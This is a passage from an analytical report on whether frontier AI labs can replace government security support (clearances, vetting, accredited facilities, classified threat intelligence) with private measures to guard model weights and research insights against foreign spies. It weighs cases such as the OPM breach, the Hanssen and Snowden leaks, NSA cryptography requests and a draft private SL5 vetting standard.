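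Consider a hypothetical case in which a chip company's chief executive loses his job after admitting to an affair with a woman suspected of spying for China. US officials believe that China's Ministry of State Security recruited her, and surveillance showed her passing information to Beijing. China denies spying, and the company's board does not think company secrets were compromised. If the officials are right, the evidence came from watching someone outside the company, which the company's security staff had no comparable power to do.

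The Nvidia case also illustrates the value of skill within companies. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, says that a spy may first approach an executive through a business introduction or a dating app, and that by the time anyone raises concerns, the executive may be unwilling to listen. He recommends teaching executives to recognise manipulation and giving colleagues a way to intervene. Companies can do both, and state surveillance does not replace either.

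### Controls that reduce the need for those powers

A lab can organize its work to need some state powers less, so it doesn't have to replace them all. Suppose a foreign intelligence service has secretly recruited an engineer. If the engineer can copy the model weights without anyone's help, the lab badly needs someone to identify the spy. The recruitment does much less damage when access requires a second person's approval and the network cannot send out files as large as the weights.

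Anthropic already has versions of both controls, which are among the ten that ai.rud.is lists from the August report. Anthropic withheld caveats on six of the ten, so outsiders can't judge how well they work. An intelligence service can also try to get around the controls by recruiting a second employee or finding a flaw in the system that enforces the rule. But each additional barrier makes the operation more expensive and easier to notice, which may be enough against a routine state operation.

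The case for private substitutes is fairly strong for weights up to SL4, but nobody has tested it at SL5. It is much weaker for algorithmic insights, which can leak in conversation. Dividing the work into compartments reduces how much each person knows and hinders the research somewhat, but the people who design a frontier model still have to know a good deal about it. Protecting what they know depends on choosing them well and learning early that someone is trying to recruit them.

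## The case that the state is a poor or costly supplier

Even if labs need help that only a government can provide, they may be better off without it, because the government might provide it badly or ask too much in return. Critics who take this view point to how often the US government has lost its own secrets, and to what labs might have to give up, such as foreign colleagues and control over their own research.

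### Secrets the government has lost

In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which then ran most of the government's background checks, disclosed that hackers had copied records on about 22 million people. US officials blamed China. The files included 5.6 million sets of fingerprints and the forms on which applicants for security clearances list their debts, drug use and foreign contacts. The hackers got in with a contractor's login, and OPM did not require a second proof of identity from everyone who logged in. Its inspector general had criticised its security for years.

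This is a problem for proposals to have the government vet lab staff. Vetting gathers the facts that a foreign intelligence service would most like to know about a person and puts them in one place. If the government cleared 2,000 people at a lab, it would hold a list of who they were and how someone might put pressure on them, and the lab could not protect that list. A different agency took over the checks in 2019, so OPM's mistakes are a poor guide to how safe the files are now, but any vetting programme would create such a list.

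Cleared staff have also taken secrets out themselves, as in these five well-known cases.

| Person | What they took | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Hanssen, FBI, 1979–2001 | Secrets sold to Soviet and then Russian intelligence | The FBI never gave him a polygraph test, and spent years suspecting a CIA officer instead |
| Chelsea Manning, US Army, 2010 | Hundreds of thousands of military and diplomatic documents | Analysts could copy secret files onto ordinary discs |
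| Edward Snowden, NSA contractor, 2013 | About 1.5 million documents, by a House committee's count | Administrators had very wide access, and his site lacked the NSA's newest software against leaks |
| Joshua Schulte, CIA, 2016 | The agency's hacking tools | Staff shared administrator passwords, and controls on removable drives were weak |
| Jack Teixeira, Air National Guard, 2022–23 | Secret documents, which he posted in an online chat group | Supervisors noticed him reading intelligence he did not need and failed to report all of it |

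Most of these agencies let a cleared person read or copy far more than the job required. A lab can fix that without the government by limiting access, much as Anthropic has begun to do with its weights. The cases therefore show that a clearance is not enough by itself, but they don't show that clearances don't help.

Hanssen is the most relevant of the five because, as far as the public knows, he is the only one who was working for a foreign intelligence service. He was also a counterintelligence officer. Eric O'Neill, the former FBI operative who now advises companies on spies, worked undercover as his assistant to help catch him.

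Large leaks are rare relative to the roughly four million Americans who were eligible to see classified information in 2019, but the public record probably leaves out many thefts. The CIA's own reviewers concluded that the agency might still not have known Schulte's material was missing if it had gone to a foreign state instead of to WikiLeaks, which published it.

The latest embarrassment came in November 2026, when the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) confirmed a breach of an unclassified open-source intelligence system (Starks, *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI*, 2026). The system searches public and commercial data, and officials said the hackers had not reached classified systems (Inquisitr, *CIA suffers cyberattack that exposed unclassified data, AP reports*, 2026). Early reports did not explain how the hackers got in, and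 it was unclear at the time who they were or exactly what was lost (Associated Press, *An Unclassified CIA System Was Breached in a Cyberattack, AP Source Says*, 2026).

This breach, like the theft of Microsoft executives' emails, was of a system that the organisation had not built to its highest standard. If the officials are right, its separation from the secret systems held, which counts slightly in the government's favour.

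### Keeping a file safe while people use it

Some people, including the more pessimistic experts RAND interviewed, doubt that anyone, public or private, could keep a model's weights from a top state attacker for long.

Model weights are harder to protect than a paper document, which a government can lock in a safe and open twice a year. Weights are useful only while they are loaded onto chips and answering questions, and researchers constantly make new versions as they improve a model. Each copy, and each person or program that handles one, gives an attacker another chance, and the attacker needs to succeed only once. If a lab had a 10% chance of losing its weights in any one year, and the years were independent, it would have a 41% chance of losing them at least once in five years.

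History offers some support. The Manhattan Project had an army's resources and a remote site in wartime, but Soviet intelligence still obtained the design of the plutonium bomb from physicists who worked there, and the Soviet Union tested a copy in 1949. Isolated networks have been breached too. Iran kept the control systems of its uranium enrichment plant at Natanz off the internet, but Stuxnet, malware widely attributed to the United States and Israel, still got in and wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges.

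Neither case closely resembles stealing weights. A physicist could carry the important facts about a bomb in his head, so the Manhattan Project is a better guide to the theft of algorithmic insights than to the theft of weights. The Natanz attackers had to get a small program into the facility, while someone stealing weights has to get terabytes out past the lab's limits on outgoing data. A lab may also not need to keep a model secret for years, since a better one will usually have replaced it by then.

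If the pessimists are right, government help only delays a successful attack, and a lab would have to decide how much a delay of, say, a year is worth. What it must give up in return for the help then matters more.

### The NSA's requests on cryptography

Events in late 2026 gave some idea of what the state might want in return for its help. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that over the summer Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause. The NSA wanted any further research confined to a small team that would coordinate closely with it, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

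Anonymous sources in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, said that all three companies had paused, Anthropic in October and Google in November. VandeHei was less sure that all of them had. The sources also said the NSA was considering several rules:

- people in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work;
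- the NSA would get a first look at any significant code-breaking findings;
- AI companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption.

Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements, or who would enforce them.

On 8 December the NSA said it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", and was working with the companies to protect them from foreign spies (The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, 2026). *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) points out that the agency did not say whether it had asked for a pause. The denial and the reports may both be accurate, because an agency can delay one field of research without slowing AI as a whole.

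One of the Reuters sources said Anthropic had lost nearly two months to the pause, and noted that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. The 90 days refers to the models' general abilities, while the pause covers only cryptography. A lab can stop looking for weaknesses in encryption and keep training its next model at full speed, so the two figures don't show that the NSA has used up most of the American lead.

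Not all the companies see the pause as a drawback, either. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said encryption was a special case in which the government was right to decide how the work proceeds and who sees it.

It is also doubtful that the government asked for the pause in return for security help. Officials mainly worried that the findings could endanger everyone's encryption, although VandeHei reports that they also feared China would steal the work from the labs. They would have had the encryption worry even about a lab that had never asked the government for anything. A lab that turns down the NSA's help to stay independent may therefore still get such requests.

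The proposed first look raises a different concern, because the NSA both breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, complained that outsiders can never tell whether "the sword or the shield" is in charge there (Wheatley, 2026, *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*). The NSA once found a serious flaw in Windows and kept it secret for years to use in its own operations. In 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published the NSA's tool for exploiting it, and the next month the WannaCry attack used the same flaw to disable computers around the world, including in British hospitals. An agency that collected the labs' best findings would have a reason to keep some of them secret and would be an obvious target for thieves.

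VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and he compares the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime". He mostly approves, because he thinks no other federal agency has the staff and skill to test the strongest models. But a company can't easily plan around rules it hasn't seen, and its customers and investors can't tell whether the decisions were reasonable.

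### Researchers who could not get a clearance

A security clearance normally requires US citizenship, and many of the people who build frontier models were born elsewhere. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers whose papers were accepted in 2022 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Among those working at American institutions, 37% had earned their first degree in the United States and 38% in China.

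That figure is several years old and covers universities as well as companies. It also does not measure citizenship, since some of the 63% have become Americans and some Americans study abroad. So it is a rough upper estimate of how many people a citizenship rule could affect, and the share at any one lab may be quite different.

A lab would lose far fewer people if only those who handle weights or the most sensitive insights needed clearances, but these are often the people it most needs. One of the Reuters sources said the government might classify the work of some non-American cryptographers, who would then not be allowed to read their own research. Companies would then have to seek exemptions or restrict key research to American staff.

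People a country excludes may also go to work for another country. Qian Xuesen helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In 1950 the US government revoked his security clearance on suspicion of communist sympathies. It held him for five years, then let him leave for China, where he led the missile programme. A rule that excludes AI researchers to keep knowledge from China could likewise send some of it there, though nobody knows how many researchers would leave.

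Foreign birth is a crude measure of risk. Klaus Fuchs, who gave the Soviet Union the plutonium bomb's design, was a German-born British citizen, but Theodore Hall, another spy at Los Alamos, was born in New York. The Manhattan Project also depended on émigrés such as Enrico Fermi and Hans Bethe. Citizenship rules would have excluded Fuchs but not Hall, and they would also have excluded much of the project's talent.

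### Depending on officials' goodwill

In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" terms in its AI contracts. Anthropic's terms did not allow the use of its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February Hegseth demanded that the company accept the new terms within three days, and it refused. On 3 March he formally found that using Claude in the department's systems was a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department ordered Claude's removal within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), which summarises the court's opinion, gives these dates.

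Two courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that in August a judge in California called the designation "unlawful retaliation" and found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion two to one. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

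The dispute has already affected the company's business. When Anthropic prepared to sell shares, it warned investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the case ended, and that customers might delay purchases or not buy at all (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

Only ten days passed between Hegseth's meeting with Anthropic and the order to remove its products. The dispute was not about whether foreign spies could steal Claude's weights. But if the company had by then moved its most sensitive work into a Pentagon-approved building, with staff whose clearances depended on a Pentagon contract, an argument about autonomous weapons could have put its defences at risk, and nobody can replace a vetting system in ten days. A threat to withdraw this kind of support could influence a company's decisions even if officials never carried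 it out.

So far this is only a possibility, and there is no public sign that the government withdrew security help from Anthropic over the dispute. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, yet by VandeHei's account it was discussing cryptography with the company while the two sides were in court. Different parts of a government can evidently treat the same firm differently. Congress could reduce the danger by making security help a legal entitlement that officials could not withdraw over an unrelated disagreement.

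However, companies can lose government security support through no fault of their own when a law lapses. The federal programme for securing high-risk chemical plants ended in July 2023 because Congress failed to renew it in time. Plants could no longer have new workers checked against the government's terrorist watch list, a check that no company can buy.

### What government oversight costs and yields

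RAND's *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines seven American regimes that make firms follow security standards, in industries including chemicals, nuclear power and health care. It finds that such regimes work less well when any one of four things is weak: leadership and resources, the security requirements themselves, the checks on whether firms meet them, and the penalties for those that don't.

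They then sketched four approaches for AI and rated each one.

| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces on all high-risk developers | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for developers that want to sell to the government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
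| Self-regulation, with voluntary government help | Low | Low | Low |

The ratings are the researchers' judgements about approaches that nobody has tried on AI labs. Security and burden rise together in these ratings, so a lab can't expect the first row's protection with only the last row's burden. The researchers warn that very strict requirements could limit innovation and keep small firms out.

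The bottom row covers shared intelligence, access to government vetting and attacks by government testers on a lab's systems, which are much of what advocates say labs cannot buy. Mitch and colleagues rate this row lowest for security because it would help only in particular areas and only at firms that chose to take part. They think most of the improvement comes from requiring every lab to meet a standard. If so, the government would be more useful enforcing a standard than supplying these inputs, and it could do that without holding a lab's secrets or clearing all its staff.

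The ratings are industry averages, so they don't measure how much those inputs would help a lab that wanted to use them. A single determined lab might gain much more than the industry as a whole.

### When a leaky government still helps

A supplier with a poor record can still be worth having. The theft of 22 million records doesn't show whether a lab would be better off with the government's help or without it.

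Government help can reduce a lab's overall risk of theft even if it gives attackers new ways in. Suppose a hypothetical lab on its own has a 40% chance of having its weights stolen over some period, and government help would stop half of the operations that would otherwise succeed, reducing the risk to 20%. Suppose the help also opens new routes, through stolen vetting files or officials with access, that carry an independent 10% chance of theft. The chance that neither the old routes nor the new ones lead to theft is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, so the total risk is 28%. The new routes would have to carry a 25% chance of theft to cancel out the benefit.

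Different numbers could reverse the answer. If the help stopped only a tenth of the operations, the risk from the original routes would be 36%, and a risk of just over 6% from new routes would leave the lab worse off. A lab that already has good controls has less to gain, so it might reasonably refuse help that a careless competitor should accept.

Some evidence suggests that government rules can help a company protect secrets. In 2009 the Wall Street Journal reported that hackers had copied several terabytes of data on the F-35 fighter, which Lockheed Martin was developing with other contractors. Officials said the most sensitive material had been on computers with no connection to the internet. If so, the hackers took much of the other data but not the data under the strictest rules. But that data may have been protected mainly by the isolation, which a company can set up without a government,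 and officials had reasons not to admit to a worse loss.

Tests would provide better evidence. Government hackers could attack a lab before and after it received classified briefings and government vetting. A comparable lab that received neither would serve as a control. Even a count of how often the hackers reached the weights would be informative. Defence contractors employ both cleared and uncleared people, so researchers could also compare how often each group steals secrets, adjusting for cleared staff's access to more valuable secrets and the closer watch investigators keep on them.

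The drawbacks of requiring clearances are easier to measure than the benefits. A lab could require them on one small team for a year, then record how many people it had to move to other work and how much later the team finished.

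## Whether a company can vet people and buildings as a government does

A lab would gain more from government clearances the less its own checks can match them. Any employer can vet its hires and lock its doors. The government can also search records that no company can see, and its approval carries legal weight.

### How a clearance works

According to RAND, people can apply for a security clearance only if a federal agency sponsors them and their official duties require classified information. The agency decides how deep the check goes by judging how much damage someone in the job could do, a step the government's *PV Basics Fact Sheet* calls position designation.

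The applicant then completes Standard Form 86 (SF-86), which is more than 100 pages long. It covers ten years of homes and jobs, as well as relatives, foreign contacts, travel, debts, arrests, drug use and some mental health conditions. Lying on it is a federal crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

Investigators, most of whom work for the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) or its contractors, compare the answers with records. They run the applicant's fingerprints through FBI files, order credit reports and ask other agencies, including intelligence agencies, what they know about the applicant. For a Top Secret clearance, they also interview the applicant and people who know them, such as colleagues and neighbours. Some agencies, such as the CIA and the NSA, add a polygraph test, which records breathing, pulse and sweating while an examiner asks about contact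 with foreign spies.

An adjudicator then decides. The Director of National Intelligence has overall authority over clearances, according to ODNI's *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards* (2024), and has issued 13 guidelines on matters such as foreign influence, debt and carelessness with secrets. An older set, in the eCFR (the government's online code of regulations), says that associating with people engaged in espionage may disqualify someone. Adjudicators consider the whole person, so a foreign relative or an old debt isn't necessarily disqualifying. A contractor's employee can usually contest an unfavourable decision under a Department of Defense directive, though it doesn't cover access to the most tightly restricted programmes.

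The checks continue for as long as the person holds the clearance. The government used to reinvestigate people every five or ten years, but it now searches criminal, financial and travel records automatically under a system called continuous vetting. Cleared people must also report their foreign travel, and the Department of the Air Force has a manual on these reporting duties.

In 2024 and 2025 a Top Secret clearance took about eight months on average, even leaving out the slowest tenth of cases. In June 2026 DCSA said AI was taking background checks from "months to hours" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). An official described software that makes "little tiny decisions" and passes them to a human, so the claim may apply to particular steps rather than the whole clearance.

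### Why a lab cannot start one itself

A company needs its own approval, called a facility clearance, before its employees can work with classified information on its premises. Under the industrial security rule that took effect in 2021, a company cannot apply for this clearance itself. A federal agency or a cleared contractor must sponsor the company and show that it needs classified information for a genuine government purpose, usually a contract. The company's top executive and security chief must also get clearances.

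The government then looks at who owns the company. A firm must report any foreign holding of 5% or more, as well as foreign directors, foreign debts and large foreign income. These rules can affect AI labs that raise money abroad. SoftBank, a Japanese company, held about 11% of OpenAI at the end of 2025. A company with a large foreign stake can still qualify, though the government may ask it to keep the foreign owner away from classified work or, in serious cases, to hand the owner's votes to cleared Americans. Foreign investors have not kept labs out of defence work. In 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI and three other AI companies contracts worth up to $200 million each.

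Even a lab with a classified contract can't use it to vet everyone it worries about. Clearances are for people who need access to the government's secrets, and under the rule contractors must request as few as they can and may not build up a reserve of cleared staff. An engineer who maintains a classified version of a model for the Pentagon could get a clearance, but a colleague who guards the weights of the next commercial model would not qualify through that work, because those weights, however valuable, are not classified information.

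Some people at private companies get clearances without a classified contract. The Department of Homeland Security can sponsor clearances for people at companies that run critical infrastructure, mainly so that they can receive secret warnings. This may help a lab's security chief, but it isn't a way to check 500 researchers. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) also describes the clearance rule that the NSA has considered for AI cryptography. That rule would cover more of a lab's staff, but only in one field.

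In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* told defence, energy and intelligence officials to form partnerships with willing AI companies within 120 days. It includes "assisting with personnel vetting" among the kinds of help they may provide, but it creates no legal right to that help, and officials can offer it only if they have the money. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (July 2026) suggests an arrangement in which the government would keep the sensitive information to itself and give the lab only a recommendation about each person's access. The lab could then benefit from the government's files without anyone getting a clearance, but it would still depend on officials agreeing to check them.

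### What the law denies private employers

A lab can't simply copy the government's vetting process. Since 1988 federal law has banned most private employers from giving polygraph tests to job applicants or routinely testing staff. An exception for investigating losses, such as those from industrial espionage, lets a lab ask an employee to take a test if it reasonably suspects them and follows strict rules. The law also lets government agencies, but not the contractors themselves, test some contractors' staff for intelligence purposes.

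Losing the polygraph may not matter much. In 2003, the US National Research Council considered a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees that included ten spies. A polygraph test sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies would also flag about 1,600 innocent people. At the same rate, a lab with 2,000 employees would wrongly suspect about 320 of them. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow, passed two polygraph tests while spying. The prospect of a test may still deter some spies or lead others to confess, which these figures don't account for.

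Employers also face limits on what they can ask. They may not ask about disabilities or require a medical examination before making a job offer, which rules out the SF-86's mental health questions at that stage. They can ask after making an offer if they ask everyone starting the same kind of work. California also restricts credit checks on applicants but exempts jobs with access to trade secrets, which would probably include a lab's research jobs.

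Another California law causes more trouble. As Just Security explains, an employer that hires an outside firm to write an investigative report on a candidate must disclose what the inquiry covers, get written permission and let the candidate ask for a copy. Tom Lyons, who works for a group that counters economic espionage, told a Senate committee that this can stop companies from checking for foreign influence, because a candidate should not see a counterintelligence assessment. A spy who read one would learn what the investigators had missed. A lab can avoid some of the problem by employing its own investigators, since these rules apply to reports from outside firms. Just Security also proposes that Congress exempt a small set of sensitive AI jobs.

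The law is strictest about nationality. Employers may not choose staff by national origin, and they may not reject refugees, people with asylum or many permanent residents for lacking citizenship unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. A lab therefore can't decide on its own that only citizens may handle its weights. In 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX for refusing to hire refugees and people with asylum. The company said export rules kept it from employing them. The department dropped the case in 2025, but a lab's lawyers would still take it into account. People on temporary visas have less protection, though employers still may not choose among them by national origin.

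The government can require a company to treat people differently by nationality, even though it forbids companies to do so on their own. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any "foreign person", even one inside the United States, could use its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees. The department lifted the order on 30 June.

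Firms that handle export-controlled technology have long had a less drastic method. Just Security describes one arms-export rule that lets an employer screen people for substantive contacts, such as regular travel to certain countries, continuing ties with their officials or business interests there. Nationality alone does not bar a person from access under this rule. A lab could ask every employee about such contacts, whatever their nationality, and this would be a better test of risk than birthplace.

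### The private version

The draft SL5 standard from Thiergart and colleagues contains the fullest plan for private vetting. It divides jobs into five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate access (SenL-1) to custody of the model weights (SenL-5). Everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", a disclosure form modelled on the government's, and the lab checks the answers against sources a company may lawfully use.

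| Level | Checks | What the employee accepts |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Disclosure form; repeat screening every 18 months at SenL-1 | Confidentiality agreement and basic monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Disclosure form and closer monitoring | Reporting foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the employee and with references | Giving notice of travel; a second person's approval for critical actions |
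| SenL-5 | The same interviews; repeat screening every 13 months | Special rules for custodians; restrictions after leaving the job |

Repeat screening every 13 months is more frequent than the government's old five-year cycle but less frequent than its automatic searches. Continuous monitoring at work makes up part of the difference, and a lab may do this better than many agencies because it can see every file an employee opens on its network.

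Thiergart and colleagues call the scheme the "strongest feasible private-sector approximation" of government clearances, but they also say private vetting is "inherently limited" and leave open whether it is good enough for SL5. They haven't settled how to screen non-US citizens and people who work in foreign offices to the same standard, or how much monitoring is practical under California and Illinois privacy laws.

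Their main safeguard against bad vetting is to require two people's approval for operations on the weights, and at least one of the two must be a SenL-5 custodian. Suppose that 50 people can give this approval and each has an independent 1% chance of secretly working for a foreign service. The chance that at least one of them does is 39%, but the chance that at least two do is only 9%, and those two would still have to find each other and act together. The risks are not actually independent, because a service that has recruited one custodian will know it needs another. The rule still makes the attacker's task much harder, but it also slows down everyone's work.

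Labs have already encountered applicants who lie about who they are. Before its shares began trading in November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had been a target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities", Constantin reports. The company also warned that states and competitors might pressure its employees.

A standard background check may not catch an impostor. In 2024 KnowBe4, a company that trains people in computer security, hired a software engineer after four video interviews and a clean background check. The engineer was a North Korean worker using the stolen identity of a real American, and KnowBe4 noticed only when he started loading malware onto a company laptop. A fingerprint check would help if the FBI had prints from either man. A lab can also make such fraud much harder by meeting applicants and examining their documents in person.

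### A recruit with a secret employer

Glenn Shriver, an American student in Shanghai, answered an advertisement for someone to write a paper on US-China relations. The people who paid him were Chinese intelligence officers, and they gave him about $70,000 in cash over several years while he applied for jobs at the State Department and then the CIA. In 2010, during the CIA's screening, he lied about these contacts in interviews and on his security clearance form, the SF-86. He pleaded guilty and got four years in prison.

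Suppose someone with the same history applied to a frontier lab instead and became a custodian of its weights. The table compares the chances of catching him.

| Step | Government clearance | Draft SL5 standard |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure form | He hides the contacts and commits a crime | He hides the contacts and risks losing the job |
| Records | Intelligence files may contain his handlers or his meetings with them | Commercial records would show that he lived in Shanghai, but probably not whom he met |
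| Money | Cash leaves little trace, though banks' reports to the government may help | Cash leaves little trace in a credit report |
| Interviews | Friends may mention the odd, well-paid writing job | The same, if the lab finds the right friends |
| Polygraph | Some agencies would test him | The lab may not test him as a routine |
| After hiring | Automatic searches of travel and financial records | Close monitoring at work, and a second person for critical actions |

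The biggest difference between government and company vetting is access to records. If American intelligence had already noticed one of a spy's handlers, a search of its files might expose the spy within hours, but no amount of money would let a lab run the same search. If nobody had noticed the handlers, the spy would look equally clean to both. The public record doesn't make clear how the government learned about Shriver, so his case doesn't show which of the vetting steps works.

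The lab has the advantage in the last row, because a CIA trainee could expect to see many secrets, whereas a custodian under the draft's rules could not copy the weights without a colleague's help.

### Buildings

The government's most sensitive rooms, SCIFs, follow public construction standards, and many companies know how to build them. The draft's version is a "Red Zone" that surrounds every machine and desk connected to the lab's most secret network. Its walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier that keeps people outside from understanding conversations inside. It has no windows unless safety codes require them. People enter one at a time through two interlocking doors. The draft bans wireless devices, so all equipment uses cables.

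The draft also calls for shielding against the faint radio signals that all electronics emit, which can give away secrets. Metal around the room blocks these signals, and the racks that hold the weights have further shielding that weakens the signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion. If an alarm goes off, guards must arrive within five minutes where secret material is out in the open, or within 15 minutes where it is in approved safes.

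A lab can pay for all of this, but not for the official approval that turns a secure room into a SCIF, which only a government accreditor can give. The draft assigns that role to the company's own chief security officer or site security manager. A lab that only wants to protect its own weights doesn't need permission to hold government secrets, so an accreditor would be useful to it only for finding mistakes.

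One advantage of government inspectors is their independence from the lab. A security chief who delays the opening of a multibillion-dollar data centre over a badly sealed duct will have to explain the delay to the chief executive, but a government inspector will not. A lab could get much of the same benefit by hiring an outside auditor and promising in advance to accept the result.

The government's other advantage is knowledge, which is harder to replace. The 1992 standard that the draft uses for radio emissions is public only with parts blacked out, and the people who know what a foreign service can currently pick up mostly work for the government. In the 1980s the United States stopped building its new embassy in Moscow after discovering that Soviet workers had hidden listening devices in the structure. A private inspector may know how to test a wall against the published standard but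 not what the latest devices look like.

Thiergart and colleagues ask for advice on whether self-certification provides any meaningful assurance. They also think that rules written for offices full of paper may need a new version for data centres, and that a lab concerned only with theft of weights could leave out some requirements. Experts disagree about how much shielding is necessary. Among those Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked, people from the intelligence community mostly considered such measures essential, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the cost. The intelligence veterans may know about attacks that the others don't, or they may just be used to working in shielded rooms.

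### National laboratory sites

An AI lab could also move its most sensitive work to a site where the government already vets people and buildings, such as one of the Energy Department's national laboratories. These include Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, which design nuclear weapons. Contractors run most of the national laboratories, so thousands of private employees already hold clearances. The weapons laboratories also have armed guards, approved buildings and counterintelligence staff. In 2025 OpenAI installed one of its models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos for government scientists.

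That arrangement protects a copy of a finished model. Training new models at such a site would be a much bigger change, because the researchers would have to go there too, and those without clearances could not enter the classified areas. The site would also be far from San Francisco, where many of the researchers live.

The Energy Department has also offered companies federal land, and in 2025 it chose four sites for private AI data centres, in Idaho, Kentucky, South Carolina and Tennessee. Such a site can bring a good power supply and a protected perimeter, but leasing it does not by itself give the tenant's staff security clearances or get its building accredited. A data centre there might be safer from intruders than one in a business park, but no safer from its own employees. For full protection, a lab would need a contract that put its work under the department's security rules, and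 it would give up some control as a result.

### Secrets that people carry in their heads

Two-person rules and thick walls do little to protect algorithmic insights, which can leak in conversation. The lab also can't take the knowledge back when a researcher leaves. California, where most of the labs are, doesn't enforce noncompete agreements, so the "post-employment restrictions" in the draft standard can have only a limited effect. Vetting therefore matters more for insights than for weights, because it is one of the few controls that work before someone learns the secret.

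RAND has a separate scale for this problem, with five insight security levels that match the same five classes of attacker. A lab meets the standard for weights first and then adds measures for insights. It may reasonably choose different levels for the two, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights. The demands on staff rise quickly:

- At level 2, employees get security training, and the lab has a proper procedure for when they leave.
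- At level 3, it screens new hires and uses software to look for unusual behaviour.
- At level 4, employees report their relationships, follow strict rules on foreign travel and take compulsory holidays, so that a replacement might notice anything odd.
- At level 5, only people with clearances or equivalent checks may learn certain insights. They can't work on them from home, and the lab may need living quarters on site.

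Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't expect a lab to catch every spy. At level 4 they rely on dividing the research into compartments, so that a planted employee learns about only one area. They admit that finding such a person "remains difficult" and call cleared staff a more direct defence, "though still imperfect". Compartments also hinder research, because AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas. At level 5 nobody may belong to more than one of the top compartments.

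The experts RAND consulted considered spies and careless talk the most serious threat to insights. Only three of the 20 workshop participants specialised in human intelligence, so this view does not just reflect specialists promoting their own subject. But only one was an AI researcher, which makes the group a weaker guide to how much these measures would hinder research.

An OpenAI engineer has been accused of planting a listening device in a conference room. If guilty, the engineer was an insider who wanted to hear more than the job allowed. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers saw the case as a reason for tighter limits on what employees can access. Those limits would help protect documents and meetings, but they would not help with a senior researcher whose job is to know how the whole model works.

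### What stays with the state

A lab could not grant clearances, accredit a SCIF, give routine polygraph tests or make it a crime to lie on its forms, however much it spent. The most important thing it would lack is the government's files, because a clearance without them would be little more than a long questionnaire and some interviews. Nobody outside the government knows how often the files expose a spy who would otherwise have been hired. They may do so very rarely, since a competent intelligence service takes care to recruit people its opponents have not noticed.

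A company can legally do other parts of the process, but probably not as well as a government. Former FBI agents can conduct a good interview, but a reference may be less frank with a company than with a federal investigator. Checking someone's life in another country is hard for a private investigator, and often for a government one too.

A company can get some of the state's help with vetting without clearances, as nuclear power plants do. Their operators do most of their own vetting, including psychological assessments, and federal law requires them to send each worker's fingerprints to the FBI through the nuclear regulator. A similar law for AI labs would need to cover more than criminal records, since Shriver would have passed that check. It would have to let intelligence agencies search their files for a person's name and tell the lab whether to keep that person away from its secrets.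 The agencies would also need a way for people to challenge mistakes, because a wrongly flagged researcher might lose a career without learning why.

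## Whether secret government knowledge of attackers has a private equivalent

The files that make government vetting useful are part of a larger store of secrets about foreign spies and hackers, which officials call classified threat intelligence. It covers who is attacking, how, and whom they plan to attack next. A lab learns about attackers mainly from its own logs and security companies' reports. Both depend on an attack having already reached somebody's systems, whereas an intelligence service can watch attackers before they strike.

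### What the secrets contain

The newspaper de Volkskrant reported in 2018 that the Dutch intelligence service had broken into the network of a Russian hacking group in 2014. Dutch officers also took over a security camera near the hackers' office, so they could see who came to work. They watched the group attack the US State Department and warned the Americans. A company that did the same would break the law in most countries.

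| What a state may know | How it finds out | Closest private source |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker's plans | Intercepted messages, or an agent inside the foreign service | Guesses based on past attacks |
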